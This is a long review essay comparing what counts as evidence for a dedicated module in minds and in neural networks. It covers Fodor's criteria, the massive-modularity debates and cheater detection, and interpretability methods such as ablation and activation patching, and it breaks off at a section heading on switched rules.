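# Standards of evidence for claiming that a dedicated module exists, in minds and in neural networks

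## What does it mean to say that a mind or a neural network has a module?

A module is a part of a mind, a brain or an artificial neural network that researchers believe is dedicated to one kind of task. Psychologists have proposed modules for recognising faces, parsing sentences, estimating number and spotting people who cheat in an exchange. Leda Cosmides proposed the last of these in 1989, and it became one of the best-known claims of evolutionary psychology, which explains mental mechanisms by the problems natural selection shaped them to solve. More recently, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the insides of trained neural networks to work out how they produce their outputs, have made similar claims about circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts and connections that they hold responsible for a given behaviour.

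Neither psychologists nor interpretability researchers can observe a module directly. Psychologists infer modules from people's answers and errors, brain scans and the effects of brain damage. Interpretability researchers have an easier task in one way, because they can read and change every number in a network, but the numbers aren't labelled with what they do. Both groups have to decide what would count as finding a module, and that depends on what they mean by the word.

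### Fodor's nine features

The modern argument starts with *The Modularity of Mind*, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor published in 1983. Fodor gave nine features typical of the systems he had in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), an entry that takes its title from the book, explains them roughly as follows:

1. Domain specificity: the system operates on only one class of content, such as faces or the sentences of a language.
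2. Mandatory operation: it runs whether or not the person wants it to. Native speakers cannot hear English as mere noise.
3. Limited central accessibility: its intermediate steps stay out of consciousness. A listener gets the meaning of a sentence and none of the stages that led to it.
4. Speed: it takes half a second or less. People who repeat speech as they hear it lag by about 250 milliseconds.
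5. Informational encapsulation: while it works, it cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind.
6. Shallow outputs: it delivers results that are cheap to compute and not very specific, "dog" rather than "proton".
7. Fixed neural architecture: it has circuitry in the brain to itself.
8. Characteristic breakdown: damage can remove this ability and spare others, as when someone loses only the ability to recognise faces.
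9. Characteristic development: it appears on a schedule, as language does, with single words at about 12 months and complex grammar at about 24.

Fodor counted a system as modular if it had most of these features to an appreciable degree. He gave encapsulation far more weight than the rest, partly because it helps to explain several of them. A system that can consult little information can work fast, with little computation, and without regard to what the person wants. The usual example of encapsulation is the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length with arrowheads pointing inwards on one and outwards on the other. The lines still look unequal to a viewer who has measured them because, on Fodor's account, the visual system has no access to the viewer's knowledge of their lengths.

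Testing for encapsulation is difficult because the verdict depends on where the experimenter has already drawn the system's boundary. In the McGurk effect, an experimenter plays the sound "ba" over a video of someone saying "ga", and viewers hear "da". The philosopher Jesse Prinz took this as evidence against encapsulation, since what people see changes what they hear. A defender can answer that speech perception is a single encapsulated system that receives input from both senses. In another illusion, people who see one flash while hearing two beeps report two flashes. The defender's answer works less well here, because no plausible single-domain system would take in both flashes and beeps.

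Fodor confined modules to perception and language. He argued that forming a belief can draw on anything a person knows (botany might turn out to bear on astronomy), so no encapsulated system could do it. Massive modularity is the opposing thesis that the mind consists largely or wholly of specialised modules, including modules for reasoning and judgement. Its defenders argue from natural selection and from the limits on what a mind can feasibly compute, but they had to change the definition of a module to hold this view.

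### Modules as specialised functions

Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, stated the changed definition most plainly. They define a module as a functionally specialised mechanism that takes in information of a definable form, performs a particular operation on it, and evolved because this improved its owners' fitness. It may or may not also be fast, automatic or encapsulated. Skin, the liver and the aorta are all specialised too, and it would be hard to write one list of features that picks out all of them. An experiment showing that an ability is slow, or open to outside information, therefore does not refute the claim that it depends on a module in this sense. For example, a mechanism for judging how often things happen might have access to information from all over the mind but process only what arrives in the form of frequencies. It would fit Barrett and Kurzban's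 definition, although Fodor would not have called it encapsulated.

The looser sense has a drawback, which Barrett and Kurzban more or less accept. Because every system in the brain carries out some specific task, they see little use in asking whether a given system is modular and would rather ask what it computes. This makes the general claim that minds have modules almost impossible to refute, so only claims about particular mechanisms run a real risk of being wrong.

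Other authors take positions in between. Peter Carruthers, a philosopher who defends massive modularity, requires only that a module not draw on *all* the information in the mind, whereas Fodor's module could draw on none from outside. In *Massive Modularity*, Villena (2023) distinguishes three meanings of "domain-specific". A mechanism may respond only to certain inputs, it may solve only one class of problem, or, if the "module" is a body of knowledge such as folk physics, it may concern a single subject.

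### A quarrel over words?

Because "module" has so many senses, the two sides may never have disagreed. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021) drew that conclusion about some forty years of argument in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*. Borrowing from Daniel Dennett and David Marr, they distinguish three levels at which one can describe a mind. At the intentional level, there is a person who sees, remembers and decides. At the functional level, there are only mechanisms, each turning certain inputs into certain outputs. At the implementational level, there are neurons and their chemistry. On their reading, Fodor's encapsulation belongs to the intentional level. A module in his sense lacks access to what the person knows, which makes sense only if the person is a central place where everything else comes together. At the functional level, that centre is itself a set of mechanisms.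 None of them has access to everything, so none is more encapsulated than another.

Pietraszewski and Wertz argue that evolutionary psychologists were working at the functional level all along. Their cheater-detection module detects when someone deliberately tries to get a benefit without meeting its requirement, and passes this information to systems that organise a response. That definition does not require the process to be automatic or fast, or its parts to serve nothing else. Similarly, making a chair and making a canoe are different sets of operations, even though both may involve a hammer and a saw. On this view, showing that reasoning about cheaters shares some processing with reasoning about, say, rival groups does not refute the claim that a cheater-detection module exists in the functional sense. Pietraszewski and Wertz want authors to write "intentional modularity" or "functional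 modularity", and want evolutionary psychologists to stop using the word "modularity" altogether. They add that massive modularity, read functionally, is "boringly axiomatic", because natural selection produces only functions, their by-products and noise.

Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, replies that many people on both sides have been arguing about domain specificity, so this diagnosis fails, because it requires all the critics to mean Fodor's encapsulation and all the defenders to mean bare function. Some critics who study primate intelligence define modules as domain-specific, and so do John Tooby and Cosmides, whose "content-specialized" mechanisms include modules for face recognition, tool use and child care. A mechanism can be domain-specific whether or not there is a central "you". The two camps therefore disagree at a single level about a factual question,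 whether the human mind also contains domain-general mechanisms, which operate on many classes of content. Egeland mentions that they could make different predictions about whether people who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on the others.

Nor, for Egeland, does natural selection settle the matter in advance. His illustration is the Price equation, in a simplified form:

Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) / w̄

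Here z̄ is the average value of some trait in a population, and Δz̄ is its change over time. The equation sets that change equal to the covariance between each individual's fitness wᵢ and its trait value zᵢ, divided by the average fitness w̄. With a few more assumptions, one can derive from it the conditions under which selection favours helping a relative, but not the claim that minds consist of domain-specific parts.

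Egeland has the stronger case in this exchange, though one of his sources supports him less than he suggests. He quotes Barrett and Kurzban for the view that specialisation necessarily brings domain specificity. They do hold that view, but they also say that a "domain" can be any formal property by which a mechanism selects its inputs, and need not be a subject matter. A mechanism that accepted any pair of numbers would then be domain-specific, so calling it that adds little to calling it a mechanism. Tooby and Cosmides's list is harder to interpret so weakly. Pietraszewski and Wertz are right that shared parts are evidence against dedicated machinery, but not against the claim that some set of operations detects cheaters. Egeland accepts their advice that authors should name their level of analysis, and adds that authors should also name the Fodorian features they have in mind and derive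 predictions from them.

### The parts of a transformer

Engineers specified the physical parts of an artificial network, so the list of those parts, at least, is not in dispute. A language model takes in a text and computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. Most current language models are transformers, and interpretability researchers commonly describe them in the terms laid out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

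The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector starts off the token's residual stream, a running total to which every later layer adds. GPT-3, a model from 2020, had 96 layers. Each layer begins with a row of attention heads, which work side by side and move information from one token to another. In "The Colosseum is in", a head might carry information about the landmark to the position of "in", where the model has to make its prediction. For the token at position i, a head's output is

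h(x)ᵢ = W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the vector at position j. The number Aᵢⱼ sets how much position i takes from position j, and the matrices W_V and W_O set what information the head picks up and in what form it delivers it. After the heads comes an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), which works on each token separately. It consists of neurons, simple units that respond to patterns in the vector, and there are typically four times as many of them as the vector has numbers. Heads and MLP blocks only ever add to the residual stream, although a later part can cancel what an earlier one put there. At the end the model converts the total into logits.

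All the parts share one stream, but they can keep their messages separate by using different directions in it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. A single head often uses 64 or 128 of them. Such a set of directions is called a subspace, and it may involve many neurons.

The word "circuit" goes back to *Zoom In*, a 2020 article on image-recognition networks, which defined it as a computational subgraph made up of a set of features and the weights that connect them. Weights are the numbers that training fixes. A feature, in that article, is a direction in a layer's activations, which are the numbers the network computes for each input. Researchers who study language models more often build their circuits from components, meaning attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and they differ on whether the set must be minimal. *Intrinsically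 Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes circuits as minimal sets of components causally responsible for a behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, test only that the set is sufficient for the behaviour and don't claim that it is the smallest such set. In their usage, being part of a circuit does not by itself show that a component does anything.

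The parts that engineers designed, such as neurons and attention heads, may also be the wrong parts to study. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things. The paper divides the work of interpreting a network into breaking it into pieces, describing what each piece does, and testing the description. When a test fails, the description may be wrong, or the researcher may have divided the network into the wrong pieces.

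### Ablation and activation patching

Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and a researcher wants to know which components are responsible. The simplest method is ablation. The researcher disables a component by replacing its output with zeros, with its average output over many texts, or with its output on another input, and then checks whether the model still answers "Rome". Zeros are the crudest choice because zero has no special meaning inside the network, and *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for such experiments, warns that zero ablation always puts the network in a state outside its normal range.

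Replacing a component's output with zeros or averages also tests for several functions at once. The prompt is in English, mentions the Colosseum, and asks for a location, so ablating a component that handles any one of these may spoil the answer. Activation patching narrows the test by copying activations from one run of the model into another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's version of the example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of one MLP block, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved output in place of the block's own. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that block carries information about which landmark the sentence names. The researcher repeats this for every block. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so parts that deal only with those facts do not affect the result. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo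 è dentro" would instead show which blocks carry information about the language.

The direction of copying also matters. Here the Colosseum prompt is the clean prompt and the Louvre prompt is the corrupted one. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether a part is necessary for the right answer, and copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether the part is sufficient to restore that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give different results, using an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one later neuron responds to the combination. Corrupting either of them breaks the answer, so both are necessary. Restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, but restoring the head alone does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing.

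Ablation can also make an important part of a real model look minor. When a researcher disables certain attention heads, backup heads that normally do little take over part of their function. McGrath and colleagues, who named this the Hydra effect in 2023, measured the compensation at about 70 per cent.

### Four claims behind one word

Someone who announces a module, or a circuit, for a task may be claiming any of four things:

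1. Contribution: the part makes a difference to performance on the task.
2. Specificity: the part serves this task and few others, so that disabling it harms this task much more than the rest.
3. Computation: the part carries out a stated operation, such as adding two numbers, or checking whether someone who took a benefit has met the requirement.
4. Origin: the part is there because evolution, or training, favoured doing this task.

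Anyone who uses Barrett and Kurzban's definition of a module is making claims about computation and origin. Fodor's claim that modules have a fixed neural architecture is about specificity. The example of the chair and the canoe is meant to show that evolutionary psychologists need not make that claim.

A brain region can contribute to a task without being specific to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain, becomes active when people look at cars and birds as well as faces, though researchers once thought it was dedicated to faces. Similarly, Broca's area, which researchers once assigned to speech production alone, also plays a role in recognising and sequencing actions. Activity during one task is some evidence that a region contributes to that task, but it doesn't show whether the region also contributes to tasks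 that haven't been tested. A defender of a face module can reply that activity for cars doesn't prove that recognising cars depends on the region. Testing that would require seeing what happens when the region stops working.

Researchers can do that in a network, but the computation claim may still not follow. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, on sums with clock times. Ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, making it about six and a half times less probable. On the other kinds of task compared, including ordinary arithmetic, dates and factual recall, the drop never exceeded 0.486 nats, a factor of about 1.6. The heads therefore contribute to clock arithmetic and are fairly specific to it, at least among the tasks Quirke tried.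 Restoring the leading head's normal activation over the words of the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage on the clock-time sums.

Quirke tested whether this head sends the rest of the model an instruction to add by copying its activation from a prompt that asked for addition into a matched prompt that asked for subtraction. The log-probability of the answer to the addition prompt rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the copied activation came from a control prompt that also asked for subtraction. The activation therefore carries something about the prompt in general, not the operation of addition. The head could still help with a sum without holding a movable instruction to add. Quirke, who ran the full transfer test on roughly 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, also does not conclude that no other part of these models holds such an instruction.

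Claims about a module's origin need a different sort of evidence. Dan Sperber's *In defense of massive modularity* (2001) remarks that Fodor concentrated on the architecture of modules and said almost nothing about their evolution. These are separate questions. Brain damage can impair reading in people whose minds are otherwise normal, which suggests that reading depends especially on some particular machinery. Yet writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for natural selection to have built that machinery for reading. Barrett and Kurzban allow that a specialised mechanism can come to process material for which it did not evolve. Likewise, developers train a language model to predict text of every kind, so if five heads matter for clock times, some other regularity in that text may have shaped their weights. Ablating the heads in the finished model does not show which regularity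 did.

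## Do evolution and training give reason to expect specialised modules?

Evolutionary psychologists often start with the problems that human ancestors had to solve and conclude that natural selection would have built a separate mechanism for each. If they are right, a researcher who proposes a particular module is probably right even before she runs any experiment. One could reason the same way about an artificial network, since it also has to solve many different problems during training.

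### Two arguments from adaptive problems

In *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, Samuels (1998) finds two general arguments for massive modularity in the work of Cosmides and Tooby, which he calls the optimality argument and the solvability argument.

The optimality argument concerns adaptive problems, which are recurrent problems, such as finding a mate or escaping predators, whose solution helped an organism to reproduce, however indirectly. A mechanism that handles a single problem can be fast and reliable, whereas a general one must compromise between competing tasks. Selection favours better solutions, so on this argument specialised mechanisms should have displaced general ones. Humans of the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago, had to find food, navigate, choose mates, raise children, trade favours and avoid poisonous plants, so their minds,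 and ours, should contain many specialised mechanisms.

The solvability argument is bolder. Cosmides and Tooby hold that a mind with nothing but general mechanisms could not have kept its owners alive, for three reasons. One is that what counts as a mistake depends on the domain. In choosing a mate it is a mistake to pick a close relative, and in an exchange it is a mistake to be cheated, so a general learner has no single standard by which to correct itself. Another is that some of what matters for reproduction is invisible within one lifetime. Their example is the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, on which X should help Y whenever

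Cₓ < rₓᵧBᵧ

Here Cₓ is the reduction in X's chances of reproducing, Bᵧ is the increase in Y's, and rₓᵧ is their relatedness, which is one half for full siblings. Selection therefore favours helping a full sister only if she gains more than twice what the helper loses. People who help a sister cannot observe whether they helped too much or too little by this measure. The remaining reason is combinatorial explosion. A mechanism with no prior information about what is relevant must consider every alternative, and twenty yes-or-no choices give more than a million combinations.

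Other defenders of massive modularity reason similarly. Woodward and Cowie, in *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules*, quote Carruthers as saying that in biology distinct functions predict distinct mechanisms, so we should expect separate learning mechanisms for judging number, predicting collisions and working out what other people think. Sperber went furthest, proposing in 1994 that the mind is modular through and through, with some modules as small as a single concept. He recalls in *In defense of massive modularity* that Tooby gently warned him against going too far.

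### A general reasoner with a library

Samuels thinks both arguments fail even if selection produces good designs. He describes an alternative, which he calls the library model, in which people are born with specialised bodies of knowledge, about physical objects or other minds for example, but use a general-purpose mechanism to reason with them. Perception and language could still be modular on this model, which excludes only specialised mechanisms for reasoning and judgement.

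Whether the optimality argument counts against this model depends on what a "solution" to an adaptive problem is. If a body of knowledge can be a solution, selection for specialised solutions might have produced a library just as easily as a set of modules. If only a mechanism can be a solution, Cosmides and Tooby compare specialised mechanisms with too weak an alternative, a general mechanism that treats every problem alike. A reasoner that consults facts about kinship when it deals with kin does not do that.

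Samuels answers the solvability argument in the same way. Each of its three reasons shows at most that people need some information they could not have learned. A general reasoner could be born with that information, for example that incest is a mistake or that one should help a sister more than a cousin. This knowledge would also reduce the number of alternatives the reasoner has to consider.

This reply succeeds against both arguments as they stand, but it is harder to say what evidence would favour one model over the other. Carruthers suggested two tests in comments on a draft of the paper. If autistic people lack only a body of information about other minds, it should be possible to teach it to them. And if a general reasoner has to work through everything a person knows about minds, people should be slow at judging what others think, but they are fast. Samuels answers that teaching would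 fail if the brain region that stores such information is damaged, as it may be, and that chess players also draw on a great deal of knowledge quickly, though nobody thinks they have a chess module. The reply about teaching makes the two models harder to tell apart, because if information about each subject is stored in its own part of the brain, damage to one part has the same effect on behaviour as damage to a module.

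### One mechanism for each problem?

Woodward and Cowie object to an assumption that the library model does not address, that specialised solutions are usually better. Which design is better depends on how variable the environment is, how harmful each kind of mistake is, and how many resources it takes to build the ability to avoid it. Early humans seem to have lived through highly unstable climates and social conditions, which would have favoured minds that could learn new things quickly.

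They also doubt that selection builds one mechanism per problem, because it tends to reuse what is already there. Feathers first kept animals warm and only later served for flight, and the same family of genes controls the growth of a chicken's legs and wings. Mental tasks overlap too. To judge how many objects are in view, a person has to pick them out by perceiving depth and edges, which many other tasks also require. It is unclear whether this amounts to one module or a dozen. Across species, the sizes of different brain structures also rise and fall with the size of the whole brain, which suggests that selection cannot easily enlarge the regions for one ability alone.

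A defender can fall back on the functional sense of "module", but Woodward and Cowie answer that the claim is then trivial.

A need for innate guidance does not imply a module either. Newborn babies prefer to look at patterns that loosely resemble a face, and find this rewarding. That bias would not enable them to recognise anyone, but it gives the cortex a great deal of practice with faces, and the resulting circuits may come to behave like a face-recognition module. On this account, the specialised circuits develop through experience, guided by a preference that natural selection produced.

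### Could a mind made of modules think?

In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor argued that massive modularity cannot account for ordinary good reasoning. On the best theory he knew of, mental processes are computations, and a computation responds only to the representations it operates on. But sensible people also respond to context, which can include anything they know, as he had argued in 1983. Fodor saw this as a problem for the computational theory of mind in general. He allowed that massive modularity, if true, would remove or at least postpone the problem, but he thought it was plainly false.

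Sperber replied with the example of someone who wakes up, sees that the street is wet, and infers that it has rained. They would not infer this if they remembered that the council washes the street on the first of the month and that today is the first. Fodor would ask what made them remember the date. Sperber answers that many modules are ready to run at any moment, but there are only enough resources for some of them, and these go to the most salient information, so nothing has to decide what is remembered. The mind as a whole then responds to context although no single module does.

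Woodward and Cowie argue that combinatorial explosion is a problem for modular minds too. Either the modules feed into one another in a fixed order, which could not cope with the variety of decisions people face, or a further module collects their outputs and decides what to do. That further module would in effect be Fodor's general-purpose centre. Sperber avoids both options by proposing that modules compete for resources, but he calls this a vague line of investigation, and he doesn't show that the most salient information tends to be the information that matters. Woodward and Cowie admit that they can't explain how people cope with combinatorial explosion either, so it is a poor argument for modules.

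### Special design

Even a sound general argument would not show that any particular module exists. Biologists ask for evidence about the specific trait, a standard they usually trace to George Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). A useful trait may be a by-product rather than an adaptation, which is a trait that selection favoured because of what it does. For example, our ability to divide continuous speech into separate sounds may be a side effect of how mammals in general process noise.

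Cosmides and Tooby accept this demand. They hold that a researcher has to show that a trait is particularly well designed for its function, and that it isn't better explained as a by-product of another adaptation or of physical law. Lloyd (1999), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, argues that their work on detecting cheaters never met this standard. Their experiments showed that people reason better about some kinds of rule than others, but did not test whether the supposed mechanism is a real biological trait, whether people who have different versions of it differ in fitness, or whether it is a by-product. Cosmides instead relied on the general argument that selection must have produced specialised mechanisms, and concluded that a rival theory, on which people learn such rules from experience, must be wrong.

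Some of Lloyd's objections concern details of Cosmides and Tooby's argument. They describe a mechanism that tracks perceived costs and benefits, but selection acts on real effects on reproduction, so they would have to show that the two correlate. They also argue that intuitions about fair exchange are not learned, because people acquire them without explicit instruction. Yet young primates of other species acquire complex social skills with hardly any instruction, and nobody concludes that those skills are not learned. Lloyd also asks why the mechanism should date from the Pleistocene, since chimpanzees and bonobos appear to exchange favours too.

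Lloyd welcomes evolutionary approaches to psychology and credits Cosmides with drawing attention to costs and benefits. Lloyd's requirement that the fitness of variants be compared looks too demanding, because if every healthy person has the same mechanism, as Cosmides and Tooby believe, there may be no variants to compare. Her charge that a general argument was used in place of particular evidence does not depend on that requirement.

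### The matching problem

The philosopher Subrena Smith argues that researchers cannot get the evidence they need to explain a present behaviour by an ancient adaptation. She calls this the matching problem in *Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn't Possible* (ProSocial World, 2020). Researchers would have to identify the ancestral mechanism, show that a mechanism in living people has the function for which the ancestral one was selected, and show that it has this function because it descends from the ancestral one. Resemblance is not enough to show descent, because similar experiences could produce similar mechanisms in each generation.

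Minds leave no fossils, so evolutionary psychologists try to infer ancient mechanisms from the problems our ancestors faced. Smith objects that a problem can be described at any level of detail. Escaping predators could be one problem or many smaller ones, and each description yields a different list of mechanisms. Comparing behaviours does not help either, because two behaviours may have the same effect but different causes. Sorting behaviours by their evolved function assumes what the researcher set out to prove, and sorting them by the mechanisms behind them is circular if the behaviours are the only evidence of those mechanisms.

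The biologist Jerry Coyne replied in *Did a philosopher make evolutionary psychology impossible?* (2020), on the website Why Evolution Is True, that no research on any species could meet such a standard. Biologists compare related species, test predictions and choose the hypothesis that best explains the evidence, and they don't need to trace the nerve pathways of extinct ancestors. Steven Pinker, in a message that Coyne published on the same site, added that Smith's argument would also rule out explanations that hardly anyone disputes, such as an evolved basis for sexual desire or for protecting one's children.

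Both replies are fair, but neither man defends modules. Coyne writes that he does not know what a module is and does not much care, since very different behaviours might use some of the same neurons. Pinker thinks the word is misleading and prefers "specialisation", because the brain's systems have to communicate and share subroutines. (He also believes Fodor coined "massive modularity" as a term of abuse, but Sperber says he proposed the thesis himself.) One can accept everything they say about evolved psychology and still doubt that any part of the brain serves only one task.

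Edward Hagen, an evolutionary psychologist, gives the most detailed answer, in ProSocial World's *Is evolutionary psychology impossible*. He lists the evidence his field asks for: that ancestral environments posed a certain problem, that solving it would have raised fitness, that people can solve precisely that problem, and that the ability develops reliably in nearly everyone. He concedes that this evidence could mislead. If everybody could read and nobody remembered a time before writing, reading would look like an adaptation. He therefore also relies on evidence from other species. Smith accepts that the eye-blink reflex evolved to protect the eye, partly because all mammals have it, and Hagen points out that this is the kind of match she calls impossible. Comparison with other species fails for abilities found only in humans, such as language. For these, he hopes that signs of selection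 in the genome will eventually provide the missing evidence, but he calls the genetic evidence so far suggestive at best.

Hagen's answer changes the significance of Lloyd's remark about chimpanzees. If chimpanzees do exchange favours, the Pleistocene is no longer important, but researchers have a way to trace the ability back to a common ancestor with humans. They would still have to show that the two species use the same mechanism, not just that they behave alike.

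### A history that can be rerun

Researchers who study artificial networks have less excuse for speculation, because during training they can save checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights at a given moment. They can also train the same network again from a different random starting point. In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, the computer scientist Naomi Saphra complained that her colleagues mostly ignore this evidence and explain a finished model as if it had no past. She wants them to repeat any analysis on several earlier checkpoints.

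Part of her reason is that a structure can be a leftover, like the human tailbone. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra gives the example of networks that classify images. Their performance improved when researchers intervened during training to stop the formation of neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats, even though such neurons might seem necessary. Ablating a neuron in the finished network can also mislead. If French output gets worse, the neuron may be dedicated to French, or it may interact so strongly with the rest of the model that disabling it disrupts many things.

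Timing is a further check, because a structure responsible for an ability ought to appear at about the same time as the ability. Saphra and her colleagues saw this in a masked language model, which learns by filling in missing words. One kind of internal structure formed, and immediately afterwards the model improved quickly at some difficult points of grammar. Repeated training runs also help, because if structure and behaviour vary together across many random starting points, the link between them is unlikely to be an accident of one model.

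Saphra writes that causal claims require interventions as well as observation, just as biologists who study antibiotic resistance have to expose bacteria to antibiotics. Companies also rarely release checkpoints of their large models, which is a practical obstacle to this research.

### Networks that specialise unprompted

If the optimality argument is right, a system under pressure to do several things well will divide into specialised parts. Neuroscientists at New York University, Columbia and Stanford tested a similar prediction in 2019. They trained a single recurrent network, whose 256 units feed back into one another, on 20 tasks like those that laboratories give to monkeys. Some tasks required the network to hold a stimulus in memory, while others required it to choose between two stimuli or respond in the direction opposite to the one shown.

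For each unit i and each task, the researchers calculated the task variance, TV, which measures how much the unit's response varies from one stimulus to another. They could then compare any two tasks A and B:

FTVᵢ(A, B) = [TVᵢ(A) − TVᵢ(B)] / [TVᵢ(A) + TVᵢ(B)]

A value near +1 means that the unit distinguishes between stimuli almost only in task A, and a value near −1 almost only in task B. Across all 20 tasks, the units formed about 15 clusters. Disabling the clusters one at a time showed that one was specialised for the opposite-direction tasks, and two more for decisions about one type of stimulus each. Another cluster was active both in decisions about what was in view and in comparisons with something held in memory. Training had divided the network by the processes that tasks share rather than into one part per task, much as Woodward and Cowie would expect.

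Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, asked a similar question about faces, for which the human brain seems to have separate machinery. Networks trained only to recognise objects did poorly on faces, and networks trained only on faces did poorly on objects. Networks trained on both tasks developed a separate system for each. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the early stages of processing stayed general and the division appeared in the final ones. The article quotes Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, as saying, "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network." *A computational explanation for domain specificity in the human brain*, a talk abstract on World Wide, reports less separation when the second task involved food or cars.

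The later paper *A tale of two lexica* used networks to study how the brain represents words. It suggests that the same kind of demands may explain why two separate brain pathways each have an area for words. Miao (2025) notes that networks have also developed specialised units for recognising scenes.

These experiments show that ordinary training on two tasks can produce a specialised face system, so finding one in adults does not imply that evolution built a face module. They also support a weaker version of what Cosmides and Tooby said about compromise, since the networks did divide. Selective responses on their own are even poorer evidence of origin. In *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) randomly shuffled the weights of an image network. Some units still responded selectively to faces over 15 other classes of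 image, although neither training nor selection had shaped them.

### Saving energy or avoiding interference

A network may divide into separate parts because this avoids interference between tasks. If two tasks need different features, changing a shared weight to help one will tend to harm the other. The findings on faces fit this explanation well, because features learned for objects worked badly for faces. The weaker separation for cars also fits, if cars require much the same features as other objects.

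Another explanation is that modules save energy. A brain uses energy for every signal and connection, and it can use less by keeping units that work together close to each other. Johnston and Fusi, in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, mention theories of this type, which attribute the brain's specialised regions to limits on its connections and to the geometry of the cortical sheet.

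In the 20-task experiment, the researchers trained 256 versions of the network, varying several design choices, including penalties on active units and on large weights. These penalties are only roughly comparable to the resources brains use for signalling and wiring, since a simulated unit has no location and uses no energy of its own. The activation function, the rule that converts a unit's input into its output, affected the number of clusters far more than either penalty did. With two functions whose output can grow without limit, more than 80 per cent of networks formed more than five clusters. With two functions that level off, about 80 per cent formed only two, the lowest number the analysis allowed, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

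That result counts against cost as the main cause of clustering in these networks, but it also weakens the case for interference, because networks that had learned the same 20 tasks, with the same potential for conflict, often had hardly any specialised clusters. A system can evidently do many things well without giving each its own units. It might still keep the processes in separate subspaces, which a count of clustered units would miss. Sharing also has advantages. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* reports that networks trained on several tasks formed general representations, which let them learn new tasks from few examples.

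The order of training also mattered. When the researchers trained the 20-task network on one task at a time, as animals learn, and used a technique that protects earlier learning, its units responded to mixtures of tasks. In this respect they resembled neurons recorded in monkeys more closely than the clustered units did. So even a complete list of the problems a system had to solve is not enough to predict its structure.

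### From origin to present function

Knowing how a part arose can strengthen the case that it contributes to a task, especially if the part and the ability appear together in repeated training runs. It can also show that a part is a leftover. It is much weaker evidence that the part serves only that task, because parts acquire new uses, as feathers did. A part that arose by accident may also have become indispensable since. In a neural network, researchers can record a part's history and measure its present function separately, then check whether the two agree.

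Evolutionary psychologists infer what a human mental mechanism evolved to do largely from what it does well now. If they then cite its evolution as a further reason to believe the mechanism exists, they count the same evidence twice, unless they have independent evidence of that evolution, for example from related species or the genome.

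## Do reasoning experiments show a module for detecting cheaters?

Most of the evidence for a cheater-detection module comes from the selection task, a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. A participant reads a rule of the form "if P, then Q" and sees one side of four cards that have information on both sides. The participant must pick the cards that could show that the rule is broken. The logic is the same whatever P and Q stand for, so researchers can change the subject of the rule and see whether people reason better. Cosmides predicted that people would do much better when breaking the rule amounted to cheating.

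### Two rules with the same logic

In one version, a doctor believes that "if a person has Ebbinghaus disease, then that person will be forgetful". This is a descriptive rule, one that states how things are. Each card stands for a patient, with the disease on one side and the symptom on the other:

- Has the disease (P). This patient might not be forgetful, which would break the rule, so the card is worth turning over.
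- Does not have the disease (not-P). The rule covers only people with the disease, so nothing on the back could break it.
- Is forgetful (Q). If the back shows the disease, the patient fits the rule. If it doesn't, the rule does not apply.
- Is not forgetful (not-Q). This patient might have the disease, which would break the rule.

The right answer is therefore P and not-Q. In *Adaptations for Reasoning About Social Exchange*, Cosmides and Tooby (2015) report that only 26 per cent of 111 students gave it. People usually choose P alone, or P and Q. Across many studies, between 5 and 30 per cent of people answer correctly when the rule is descriptive, and students who have just finished a term of logic do no better than others. Using an everyday subject does not help much either. Few people solve the version in which the rule is that anyone who goes into Boston takes the subway, an example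 Cosmides and Tooby give in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Social Reasoning*.

In another version, parents tell their teenagers, "If you borrow my car, then you have to fill up the tank". This is a social contract rule, because it lets someone take a benefit only if they meet a requirement. The cards show one teenager who borrowed the car (P), one who did not (not-P), one who filled the tank (Q) and one who did not (not-Q). The right answer is again P and not-Q, and 76 per cent of participants chose it. When the rule is a social contract, usually between 65 and 80 per cent of answers are correct.

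The two problems differ in more than whether they involve an exchange. The doctor may be mistaken about the disease, whereas nobody doubts that the parents made their rule. Borrowing a car is also more familiar than an invented illness. The difference between 26 and 76 per cent shows that content matters a great deal, but it does not show which part of the content is responsible.

### Unfamiliar and switched rules

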